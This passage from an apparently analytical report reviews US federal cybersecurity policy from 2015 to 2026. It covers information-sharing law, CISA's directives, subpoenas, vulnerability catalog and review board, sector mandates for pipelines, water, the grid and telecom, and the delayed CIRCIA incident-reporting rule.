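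If Choi is right, passing the 2012 bill might still have disappointed its sponsors, because DHS would have had to write performance standards in a field where nobody could measure performance well. Daniel's advice to regulate results and leave the methods to firms faces the same difficulty. But Choi's argument is weaker against narrow minimum requirements, which the framework also lacked. A regulator doesn't need a theory of software quality to forbid factory passwords on webcams, or to give a water utility 30 days to fix a flaw that criminals are already using.

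### The 2015 information-sharing law

In 2015 Congress returned to information sharing, the part of the 2012 debate on which both parties had largely agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* compares the main bills, which all aimed to remove barriers to sharing but differed on privacy and on how the government could use the data. Congress passed the information-sharing law that December, and it stayed in force until it first lapsed in 2025.

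The law allows a company to monitor and defend its own networks and to share technical signs of an attack with other companies or the government. If the company follows the law's procedures, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the monitoring or sharing. Antitrust law does not apply to the exchange, and the public cannot obtain the data through the Freedom of Information Act. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It has no duty to share anything, to act on a warning or to fix a weakness.

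The law also required DHS to build a system for computers to exchange these warnings automatically. If one participant submitted the internet address of an attacker's server, for example, the others could block it within minutes. DHS called the system Automated Indicator Sharing, and CISA later took it over.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that the number of participants from outside the federal government rose by 13% over 2019 and 2020, though CISA had made little progress on the quality of the information. In a 2024 audit covered by The Record, the inspector general found that the number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. The federal part of the collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop.

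The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting or keeping them. But the fall in indicators came mainly from one federal agency that stopped sharing because of security concerns, as SC Media reported. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether private companies found the law useful.

The recovery is just as hard to interpret. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in a 2025 follow-up that volume had risen from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One private participant supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Everyone else together contributed between 1 and 2 million, not much more than the whole system had carried the year before. Volume is a poor measure in any case, because stale addresses count as much as useful warnings. The Internet Governance Project reports that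 many operators ignore the federal feeds because the indicators arrive without the context needed to act on them safely. Companies made a similar complaint about DHS alerts in 2005.

A joint report by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments, which Mondaq summarizes, was more favorable. It found that sharing under the law had been adequate, though barriers remained. The law also protects companies that warn one another directly or through an ISAC, but the figures for the government's own system don't count those exchanges. The case for the law may rest mostly on these private exchanges, which nobody has measured well. Legal protection did little to bring companies into the government's system, which had 87 participants from outside the federal government by 2024.

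## 2018–2024: What CISA was given to do, and what it achieved

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by renaming a part of DHS, the National Protection and Programs Directorate. Under the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, CISA's director reports to the secretary of homeland security, and the agency has two jobs. It protects the computer systems of federal civilian agencies and can give those agencies orders. It also coordinates "a national effort" to secure critical infrastructure, but in that role it mostly gives free advice. It offers infrastructure owners technical help "upon request", and the Act lets the secretary ask companies for information about threats but not demand it.

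The Act left every other department's powers as they were. The Department of Energy, for example, kept its leading role in securing the power grid. CISA could enforce one set of rules on private companies, the security program for chemical plants that Senator Grassley had criticized in 2012. Congress let that program lapse in July 2023.

CISA also shares the work of responding to attacks with other agencies. Karpf's *Who's Minding the Store?* describes how a 2016 presidential directive divides this work. CISA helps the victim protect its network, the FBI investigates the attacker, and the intelligence agencies work out who was responsible. These jobs can conflict, because the FBI wants to preserve evidence while the victim's technicians want to wipe and rebuild the machines. During a breach, a company may get calls from several agencies that each want something different. Karpf thinks CISA's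 most useful role is to give the company one place to call.

### Orders for agencies, offers for companies

Most of CISA's legal powers come from laws other than the 2018 Act.

| Power | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | 2014 law | Federal civilian agencies | Excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems |
| Emergency directive | 2015 law | The same agencies, including systems that contractors run for them | Requires a substantial threat; must be as brief and unintrusive as possible |
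| Threat hunting | 2021 law | The same agencies' networks, with or without their permission | Does not extend to private networks |
| Administrative subpoena | 2021 law | Mainly internet providers | Covers only a customer's identity, contact details and type of service |
| Free scanning | 2018 Act | Organizations that ask for it | Detects only weaknesses visible from the internet |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | 2021 law | Companies and governments that choose to join | Cannot order members to do anything |

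The secretary has legal authority to issue the directives and acts through CISA. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the White House budget office can revise or repeal a binding operational directive that conflicts with its security policies.

An emergency directive can have a large effect within hours. In December 2020 CISA told agencies to disconnect network-management software made by SolarWinds, after Russian spies hid a back door in it. Private companies that used the same software could ignore the order. The next month CISA gained the power to search agencies' networks for intruders without asking or warning them first, under a defense law that both houses of Congress had approved before the breach became public. The same law gave CISA its subpoena power and the legal basis for the Collaborative.

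### What happened when CISA warned owners

The subpoena solves the narrow problem of identifying who runs vulnerable equipment. CISA's analysts scan the internet for exposed industrial equipment, such as the controllers that run pumps at a water plant. A scan can show that a controller has a dangerous flaw but may identify it only by its internet address. The internet provider knows which customer has that address, but federal privacy law generally forbids it to tell the government without a legal demand.

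According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the agency coordinates the subpoena with the Justice Department, which can enforce it in court, and sends it to the provider. Once CISA learns who the owner is, it has seven days to notify them. The owner doesn't have to reply, and CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* confirms that they don't have to fix the flaw either. So even after CISA compels a provider to identify a water plant's owner, it can't compel the owner to make the plant safer.

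CISA then rescans to see whether the device is still exposed. It uses similar checks in a program that warns organizations about flaws ransomware gangs are known to use. The figures below come from CISA (2023), CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) and Cofield, in *CISA Through the Years*.

| Program | Warnings covered | Apparently fixed | Share |
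|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas, 2021 | 155 devices | 103 | 66% |
| Subpoenas, 2022 | 423 devices | 116 | 27% |
| Ransomware warnings, 2023 | 1,754 notifications | 852 | 49% |

The fall between 2021 and 2022 is hard to explain. CISA was looking for 25 types of device in 2022, up from 13, and some of the new types may have been harder to fix. Owners also became less responsive, with 22 of 67 not replying in 2021 and 109 of 177 in 2022. CISA moved the job of contacting owners from headquarters to its regional offices in September 2022, and said that responses improved significantly the next year. Industrial Cyber's *CISA's 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure* reports that CISA credited the subpoenas with fixes to more than 690 devices in 2023. We can't tell from that total whether the success rate recovered without knowing how many devices the warnings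 covered.

None of these programs had a comparison group. Owners replace equipment and take it offline for many reasons, and CISA acknowledges that a device's disappearance from a scan does not prove that anyone fixed it. If 20% of exposed devices would have disappeared within a year anyway, the warnings in 2022 would account for only about 7 percentage points of the 27%. CISA could measure the warnings' effect by warning some randomly chosen owners a few weeks later than the rest, though this would leave those owners exposed in the meantime.

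Even so, these figures are better evidence than CISA's activity counts. In 2024, for example, CISA sent 2,131 warnings of apparently imminent ransomware attacks, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The increase could mean that CISA got better at detecting attacks or that there were more of them.

### The vulnerability catalog

In November 2021, CISA set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of software flaws that attackers are already using. The catalog began as part of *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies, and became CISA's best-known advice to companies. A flaw qualifies if it has a standard identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists, such as an update from the software's maker.

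The catalog helps organizations decide what to fix first. Researchers find tens of thousands of new flaws a year, but CISA reported that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. An agency that works through every flaw rated "critical" may spend months on flaws nobody exploits while neglecting a less severe one that criminals use every day.

The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most newly discovered flaws in the catalog and six months to fix older ones. If an agency couldn't fix a system in time, it had to take the system off its network. CISA granted no waivers, but SecurityWeek notes that CISA also did not penalize agencies that missed the deadlines. The deadlines were also slow compared with the attackers, who by CISA's own figures used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure.

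*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) measured how quickly organizations fixed these flaws. It used internet scans by Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security, and covered more than a million organizations worldwide. The scans could detect about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog, and only on internet-facing systems.

Half of the detected catalog flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Much of this difference may have nothing to do with CISA. Nearly 60% of the catalog flaws in the sample were rated critical, the highest severity, compared with 30% of the others, and organizations tend to fix severe flaws faster. Severity doesn't explain the whole difference, since organizations fixed critical flaws in the catalog 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. But attackers were already using the catalog flaws, and a company might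 hear about that from its software supplier or the news. The study cannot separate the effect of being in the catalog from the effect of being exploited.

The federal agencies provide a better test, because only they had to meet CISA's deadlines. Edwards found that they fixed 63% more catalog flaws on time than other organizations did in relative terms, and the average difference was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and everyone else fixed 34.2%. The agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of these flaws.

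Some of the agencies' lead may have other causes. Large organizations generally fixed flaws faster in Edwards' data, and an older CISA directive already required federal agencies to address flaws in internet-facing systems. Edwards did not compare the agencies' performance before and after November 2021, which would have helped isolate the new directive's effect. But government bodies as a whole were among the slowest to fix catalog flaws. Edwards attributes this to state and local governments, which resemble federal agencies in some ways but did not have to follow CISA's directives. The new directive probably made agencies faster, but it is unclear by how much.

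It apparently did so without fines, which is encouraging for anyone who favors light regulation. But federal agencies answer to a president and a budget office that can put pressure on them. A private company that missed the same deadline would have much less to fear.

Voluntary use of the catalog does not seem to be getting more effective. The security company Tenable cites Verizon figures showing that organizations fully fixed 26% of catalog flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that sets deadlines according to risk, from three days for the most dangerous flaws to no fixed deadline for the least dangerous. The directive doesn't bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with the firms that run systems for them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*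 (2026). Because the power to issue directives covers only agencies, contracts may be the most practical way for it to reach private firms.

### Minimum standards that firms could decline

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework let each firm choose its own targets. In July 2021 President Biden told CISA to develop something more specific, and CISA published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals in October 2022. These are a short list of basic precautions, which Cofield says CISA chose to help small and medium-sized organizations decide where to spend limited money. They include changing factory passwords and using passwords of at least 15 characters. A water utility could check whether it met goals like these much more easily than whether it had followed the framework.

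The goals therefore supplied much of the minimum that the framework lacked. But like the framework, they were voluntary and gave firms no new reason to pay for security.

In May 2024 CISA turned to software makers with its Secure by Design pledge. The idea was that one supplier can remove a weakness more cheaply than thousands of customers can work around it. Signatories promised a good-faith effort over the next year towards seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords and getting more customers to install security updates. Sixty-eight companies signed at the start, and more than 200 had signed by the end of 2024.

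The pledge was not legally binding, and companies reported their own progress. It could still change behavior if customers used it to choose between suppliers, since it gave them a little of the information that Moore found missing from the software market. But the companies that sign a pledge may well be the ones that already meant to improve, so their progress would not prove that the pledge worked. The pledge also covered business software and online services but not physical devices, so it would not have applied to the makers of the webcams that hackers took over in 2016.

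### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the Collaborative in August 2021 to get companies and government agencies to work on threats together, rather than just send each other warnings. Its government members include the FBI, the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. CISA says that analysts from the member organizations talk continuously on the messaging service Slack, and that it sets up smaller groups for sensitive problems. Most joint projects involve 20 or fewer organizations. Members mark how widely others may share each piece of information. Membership has no effect on a company's chances of winning federal contracts.

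This design addresses some complaints companies had made about DHS since 2005. An engineer who receives a puzzling warning can ask the analyst who wrote it what it means, and knows roughly who else is reading the answer. But the arrangement favors firms with skilled analysts to spare. CISA tried to reach the others indirectly, by publishing what the groups learned and passing it to the ISACs.

By May 2024 the Collaborative had 321 partners, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). People who briefed the committee consistently called the Collaborative valuable and praised its fast, two-way exchange of intelligence about Russia's war in Ukraine. The committee also credited the Collaborative with substantial help in dealing with a flaw discovered in late 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number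 of programs. But the committee found the rules for joining unclear and gave CISA 60 days to write better ones. It also wanted members to focus on live threats and leave policy discussions to others.

This was a useful review but not an independent audit. CISA had asked for it, and executives from Mastercard and the security company Tenable helped write it. The committee didn't try to measure how many attacks the Collaborative had stopped or shortened.

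Other accounts were less favorable. Politico reported that leading security experts were pulling back from the Collaborative because of its politicization and lack of technical expertise (Gedeon, 2024, *Cyber pros are giving up on a key government program*). The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, found that bureaucratic problems within government could confuse participants and hinder sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*). Federal technology officials called the Collaborative promising but still in an "infantile state" (OODA Loop, *Under Fire, CISA's JCDC Continues Astride with 2024 Priorities*). These criticisms are reasonably consistent with the committee's praise, since a group of experts can be very good in an emergency and still be badly organized the rest of the time.

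GAO recommended that CISA assess whether the government had the right mix of central and sector-by-sector channels for sharing threat information. GAO also wanted measures of the results of sharing, but HSToday reported that the national cyber director's office thought these would probably take years of research to develop.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Biden ordered DHS to set up a board to investigate cyber incidents, much as aviation authorities investigate crashes, so that others could avoid the same mistakes. The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry, and CISA supported and funded it. The board could not issue subpoenas or fines. Its outside members kept their regular jobs, some at companies that competed with the ones under review.

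The board's first report, in July 2022, dealt with the Log4j flaw. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, but it warned that companies mostly didn't have to report such attacks and that many didn't collect the information. A subpoena would have been little help where no records existed. A second report, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into well-known companies. They often got around the login codes that companies sent by text message, the same outdated safeguard that Daniel used to illustrate the danger of writing methods into rules.

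The third report, published in April 2024, was about a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge proof that they had logged in to an account. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it on business and government email too. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed activity logs that it had paid extra for.

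The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". The report is the best evidence that a review can be tough without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, and the board's repeated questions led it to correct a September 2023 article that gave its theory of how the hackers got the key. The company had told the board that it had no evidence for an important part of that theory, but it did not correct the article until March 2024. The board never found out how the hackers got the key, but Microsoft didn't know either, so a subpoena would probably not have helped.

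But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The federal government was both a victim of the intrusion and a major customer, and a refusal would have been very embarrassing. The same pressures probably made Microsoft more responsive to the report. In June 2024 Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security. A less prominent company with no federal contracts could have declined to answer questions and ignored the recommendations. The board also could not compel Microsoft to produce documents it had chosen not to provide. The Biden administration wanted Congress to give the board this power, but Congress had not done so when the next administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

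Even with subpoena power, the board would not have been independent, because officials chose its cases. Biden's order required it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, which had prompted the order. Officials assigned it Log4j instead, and it never published a review of SolarWinds. A board that investigates failures by government as well as industry probably needs the right to choose its own cases.

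### Whether regulatory power would cost CISA firms' trust

Many supporters of the voluntary model fear that companies would stop confiding in CISA if it could also punish them. Suppose a water utility finds an intruder who got in through a flaw the utility should have fixed a month earlier. Its engineers have good reason to call CISA at once and describe everything if the agency can only help. But if CISA can also fine the utility, its lawyers will want to check each sentence first, and other utilities may get their warning days later. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reports that companies have long been wary of legal and regulatory scrutiny when they share intelligence with the government.

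Karpf proposes a compromise. During a national cyber emergency, CISA could compel companies to share information and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so, but it would have no authority over their everyday security. Karpf has worked in government, at the National Security Agency, and then in industry, at NTT, a technology company that has invested in its partnership with the Collaborative. The proposal would improve CISA's view of an attack in progress, but it would do little about the utility that left the flaw open, because that decision comes before the emergency.

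Many companies were not confiding in CISA to begin with, which also weakens the case for fearing a loss of trust. Most of the owners whom CISA contacted after its 2022 subpoenas never replied, even though CISA could not penalize them. Many participants had also left CISA's automated sharing system since 2020. The experts who pulled back from the Collaborative complained about politics and competence. Cybersecurity Dive found that trust declined further in 2025 after officials canceled meetings, forced out companies' regular contacts and ended a program that had made sensitive conversations easier. None of these setbacks came from a new power to set security rules. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duty was not yet in force.

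So CISA could lose companies' trust without becoming a regulator, and competent, familiar staff probably matter a good deal. But the companies that still shared information might have shared less if CISA could have fined them, and none of this evidence compares similar companies with and without the threat of fines.

The chemical plant program might allow such a comparison. When it lapsed in July 2023, CISA lost its power to regulate those plants but could still advise them. If the threat of penalties keeps companies quiet, chemical companies should then have become more open with CISA relative to companies in other sectors. Even a clear result would warrant some caution, because companies might have expected Congress to revive the program.

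Congress can also limit how a regulator uses what it learns. Companies mainly fear that what they disclose in confidence will become evidence against them. The 2015 information-sharing law already bars regulators from using threat data shared under it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. Congress could go further and put advice and enforcement in separate agencies. Either approach would make it safer for the water utility to call for help, but the regulator might then be unable to act on the best evidence that the utility was neglecting its security.

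## 2021–2026: Binding rules, one sector at a time

CISA has little power to punish private firms for weak security, but some agencies that regulate particular industries do have that power. Their authority comes from laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes, such as preventing blackouts or keeping drinking water clean. Congress rejected general cybersecurity standards in 2012, so whether an industry faces binding rules has depended largely on what those laws happened to allow.

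### The power grid and chemical plants

In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Hackers didn't cause it, but Congress responded with a 2005 law that made reliability standards for the grid mandatory and included cybersecurity among them. The system, which some people now want to copy for AI, works like this:

1. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that the industry funds, drafts a standard with experts from power companies and puts it to an industry vote.
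2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the draft or sends it back. It can order NERC to deal with a topic but cannot write the standard itself.
3. NERC and its regional partners audit power companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

FERC approved the first full set of cybersecurity standards in January 2008. Engineers who know the equipment write them, which answers the old objection that federal officials lack that knowledge. But the process is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for detecting intruders who are already inside a power company's network. FERC approved the standard in June 2025 and gave companies at least three more years to comply. The standards also leave out most local distribution lines, which states regulate.

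Chemical plants had a very different system. In 2006 Congress told DHS to regulate plants that held dangerous amounts of chemicals such as chlorine. DHS wrote 18 performance standards, one of them on cybersecurity, and each high-risk plant proposed its own way of meeting them. The law did not let DHS reject a plan just because it lacked a particular safeguard, so officials had to judge each plan on its merits. This probably explains part of the slow start that Senator Grassley complained about. The program also fell out of date despite its flexible standards. Federal auditors found in 2020 that DHS had not revised its cyber guidance for the plants in more than ten years.

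The program covered about 3,200 plants when its legal authority ran out in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate. CISA said at the time that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. For nearly 20 years it relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 it had only one full-time employee working on pipelines. But it could issue emergency security directives without first asking for public comment, and it did so three weeks after the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline.

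The first directive required the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit TSA later relaxed to 24, and to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. A second directive, in July 2021, prescribed specific safeguards and deadlines. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, cites a rule that gave pipeline operators just 15 days to fix critical flaws. An office can usually install an update by restarting a computer overnight, but a pipeline operator may have to test the update with the maker of a pump controller and then wait for a safe time to stop the pump.

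TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022 to require four results. Operators had to separate their office computers from their control systems, so that fuel could keep flowing if hackers got into the office network. They also had to control who had access, watch for intruders and reduce the risk from flaws they hadn't fixed. Each operator wrote a plan for TSA to approve and then tested whether it worked. Operators could now set their own timetable for updates, but they had to prioritize the flaws in CISA's catalog.

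This revision is a good example of what Daniel recommended, but the four "results" are capabilities. An inspector can check whether a control system still runs when the office network is down. Nobody has to measure how much safer the pipeline has become, which Choi thinks experts can't do well. But TSA has to understand and approve every plan, so the approach needs more skilled staff than a checklist would.

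The directives were also meant to be temporary. TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, but GAO's list of the rules in force in June 2026 still includes the first pipeline directive, by then in version G.

### Water and telecommunications

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no comparable emergency power, so it tried to use an old inspection program, the "sanitary surveys" in which states regularly check the equipment and operation of public water systems. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of that equipment too. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public comment the law requires, and that small systems could not afford it. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew it in October,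 so the court never decided whether it was legal.

The next month, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, as part of a campaign against devices that often still had their factory passwords. The authority switched to manual operation and its water stayed safe. An inspector could have found this kind of weakness, but states survey most water systems only every three to five years. Even if the policy had survived, it would probably have come too late for Aliquippa.

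The telecommunications rule followed a much larger intrusion. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The hackers obtained some people's private calls and messages and reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. It also proposed making carriers certify a security plan every year. In November 2025 a new majority reversed the ruling by two votes to one, saying that the earlier commission had misread the law and that carriers had agreed to improve security voluntarily.

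Both of these rules relied on new interpretations of laws that did not clearly mention cybersecurity, and neither lasted a year. The pipeline directives relied on an explicit power and have survived a change of president. But explicit legal authority is not enough if it expires, as the chemical program's did.

### What CIRCIA would require

CIRCIA is meant to replace some of this dependence on old laws with one reporting duty for every critical infrastructure sector. Congress passed it in March 2022 and told CISA to work out the details. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require a firm to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a hospital discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals had locked its patient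 records, and paid them at noon on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the attack by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

The rule covers organizations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too big to count as small businesses, as well as listed groups, such as hospitals and certain defense contractors, whatever their size (Poireault, 2026, *US*). CISA expected the rule to cover 316,244 organizations, 310,855 of them small, according to CRN's *CISA*. Almost all of them must therefore qualify through the listed groups. The largest group is 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon.

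CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, including $1.4 billion for industry, or about $4,400 per covered organization. The largest part of that is for reading and understanding the rule, since CISA expected only about two reports for every three organizations over those 11 years.

CISA did not put a dollar value on the benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the cost with an estimated $450 billion in American cybercrime losses in 2024. By that estimate, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced losses by a little over 0.05% a year. That is a small reduction, but the estimate of losses is probably rough, and reports reduce losses only if someone uses them. If reporting had begun in 2026, CISA's forecast would mean about 70 reports a day. The Congressional Research Service asked whether CISA could turn them into useful intelligence. CISA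 and its predecessors have often struggled to do this, even with far fewer reports.

If a firm failed to report, CISA would first ask it for information and could then issue a subpoena. If the firm ignored the subpoena, CISA could ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court. Officials could also bar a federal contractor from future contracts. CISA could not fine a firm just for failing to report. Emil Sayegh, whose company CyberSheath sells compliance services to defense contractors, told Poireault that the law will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". The law sets no security standards, so CISA would have that authority only over reporting.

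CIRCIA also addresses firms' fear that their confidential reports will be used as evidence against them. The public could not obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators could not use them in enforcement actions. But these protections would not cover the incident itself, or anything a firm hands over only after a subpoena. This seems sensible, because it rewards firms for reporting promptly without shielding them from punishment for what they did before the attack.

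### Why the rule is late

CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish the rule. It missed that deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. GAO reports that a lapse in government funding led CISA to cancel meetings with industry that spring and hold them in June instead. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, and no final rule has appeared since.

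Many comments on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, reduce the burden and match other agencies' rules. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* adds that companies objected to the deadlines, the definition of a reportable incident and the records they would have to keep. The proposal would require firms to keep logs, messages and technical evidence for two years after reporting. The final text is not public, so it is unclear how much CISA has changed the proposal.

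Federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, and so do pipeline operators under TSA's directive, although Mascellino writes that only the agencies must. Most private firms can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

### Whether mandates change what firms do

Healey writes that sector rules have brought "substantial improvements" but gives no figures. The rules probably achieved something, since companies generally try to avoid fines. In 2019, for example, NERC sought $10 million from one power company for 127 violations of the cyber standards. Such penalties are evidence that a regulator found violations and was willing to punish them, but not that power companies became harder to attack.

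Compliance figures have a similar weakness, though they show how little a duty may achieve when nobody checks. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to write emergency plans. The systems certify to the EPA that they have done so, but they don't submit the documents. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements of the law. Some had never changed their default passwords. The EPA may have chosen to inspect systems it already suspected, so the figure for all water systems could be lower.

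Companies tend to describe the effects of regulation as negative. In September 2025, GAO convened seven industry representatives, each from a different sector. The few benefits they mentioned were mostly free tools and advice from regulators and CISA, rather than anything the rules had made them do. Regulated companies have an interest in saying this, and seven people can't speak for their industries. But the representatives also said that small organizations often lacked the staff to comply. This is quite plausible, and it matters because small organizations have seen their risk of an incident rise the most.

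The best evidence that mandates work is probably still Edwards's comparison between federal agencies, which had to meet CISA's deadlines for fixing known flaws, and organizations that did not. A similar study of pipelines should be possible because TSA's directives apply only to the most critical operators. A researcher could compare how quickly those operators and slightly less critical ones fixed flaws visible from the internet, before and after 2021.

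### Duplicate and conflicting rules

In 2026, GAO counted 117 federal cyber rules from 37 agencies. The rules are spread very unevenly. The figures in this table are from GAO.

| Sector | Cyber rules | Rules that require incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 22 | 11 |
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Healthcare | 17 | 4 |
| Information technology | 15 | 7 |
| Communications | 8 | 1 |
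| Defense industry | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 1 |
| Food and agriculture | 1 | 0 |
| Water, chemicals and five other sectors | 0 | 0 |
| Rules covering more than one sector | 8 | 4 |

The totals exaggerate the burden on any one company. The 15 reporting rules for financial firms come from eight regulators, and no firm is likely to fall under all of them. GAO also counted regulations in which cybersecurity was a minor provision, and it admits that some of its classifications were judgment calls. The zero for water is a little misleading because it leaves out duties that appear only in a law, such as those in the 2018 law.

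Some conflicts are real, though. GAO's *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains* (2024) describes four federal agencies that gave states different rules for protecting data, even on details such as how many failed logins should lock a user out. One member of the 2025 industry panel already had to report incidents to a regulator within an hour and expected to send CISA a separate report within 72 hours. The deadlines are compatible, but the same people may have to write both reports while still trying to remove the intruder.

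Paperwork also takes up a good deal of security staff's time. According to Healey, financial firms told the White House in 2023 that their security chiefs spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance. He also cites the grid standards, which require power companies to record everyone who enters a server room and keep the log for 90 days. He says such requirements increase costs without improving security. That seems too harsh for the server-room log, since an investigator might well want to know who had been in the room. The financial firms' figure is more worrying, but it comes from the firms themselves, and some of the time they count as compliance probably goes to work they should do anyway.

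Both the Biden and Trump administrations promised to make the rules more consistent, but progress has been slow. The work of a council that Congress created in CIRCIA led to eight recommendations in 2023, including common definitions and deadlines. By May 2026, DHS had not reported whether it had acted on them. A forum where regulators discussed cyber rules had been inactive since late 2024. In September 2025, GAO asked the national cyber director's office about its plans, and it had not received an answer by June 2026.

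Progress is also hard because each regulator gets its power from a different law, and CIRCIA explicitly leaves those powers alone. A firm could send one report instead of two only if another agency already required much the same information on a similar schedule and had signed an agreement with CISA. GAO expects CIRCIA to make the duplication worse unless the rules become more consistent, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

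### Two proposals for better rules

Daniel offers five principles for regulators:

- Set a standard of care, meaning the level of security that a reasonable person would expect, and vary it by industry, importance and size.
- Keep the rules simple.
- Put more of the burden on those best able to carry it, such as software makers and internet providers.
- Don't punish a firm for every failure.
- Make rules consistent across industries and countries.

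Daniel argues for simple rules because nobody can yet say precisely how much a given measure improves security. Experts broadly agree on which practices help, however, and Daniel thinks that is enough to set a standard. This answers Choi's worry about measurement well, at least for basic precautions. All software has flaws and some attackers will always get through, so a firm that met the standard and carried out a sound response plan should not be punished even if hackers got in.

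The first and last principles are in tension, because rules that suit each industry will differ between industries. Daniel accepts differences that reflect a real policy choice and objects to those that come from bureaucratic habit. By that standard, a rule could require less of a rural water system than of a large bank, but having four different limits on failed logins would be unjustified.

Healey thinks more consistent rules would still leave regulators with a difficult choice. Rules about results run into the measurement problem, while a rule about methods, such as the 15-day deadline for pipelines, is easy to check but too rigid. A vague rule can be unfair. The Pentagon once told contractors to fix flaws "in a timely manner", in guidance it has since withdrawn. A company that took a month could have learned only afterwards that officials had expected a week.

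Healey proposes replacing periodic paperwork with continuous testing. Companies could write their security policies in a machine-readable format, so that their systems would automatically report whether they complied. They could also have software attack their networks continuously, instead of hiring testers once or twice a year. The most ambitious version is "chaos engineering", which Netflix has practiced for years. Netflix shuts down parts of its own system at random, and its engineers have learned to build a service that keeps working. If a regulator asked such a company whether it could recover from an outage, the company could point to ten outages it had handled that day.

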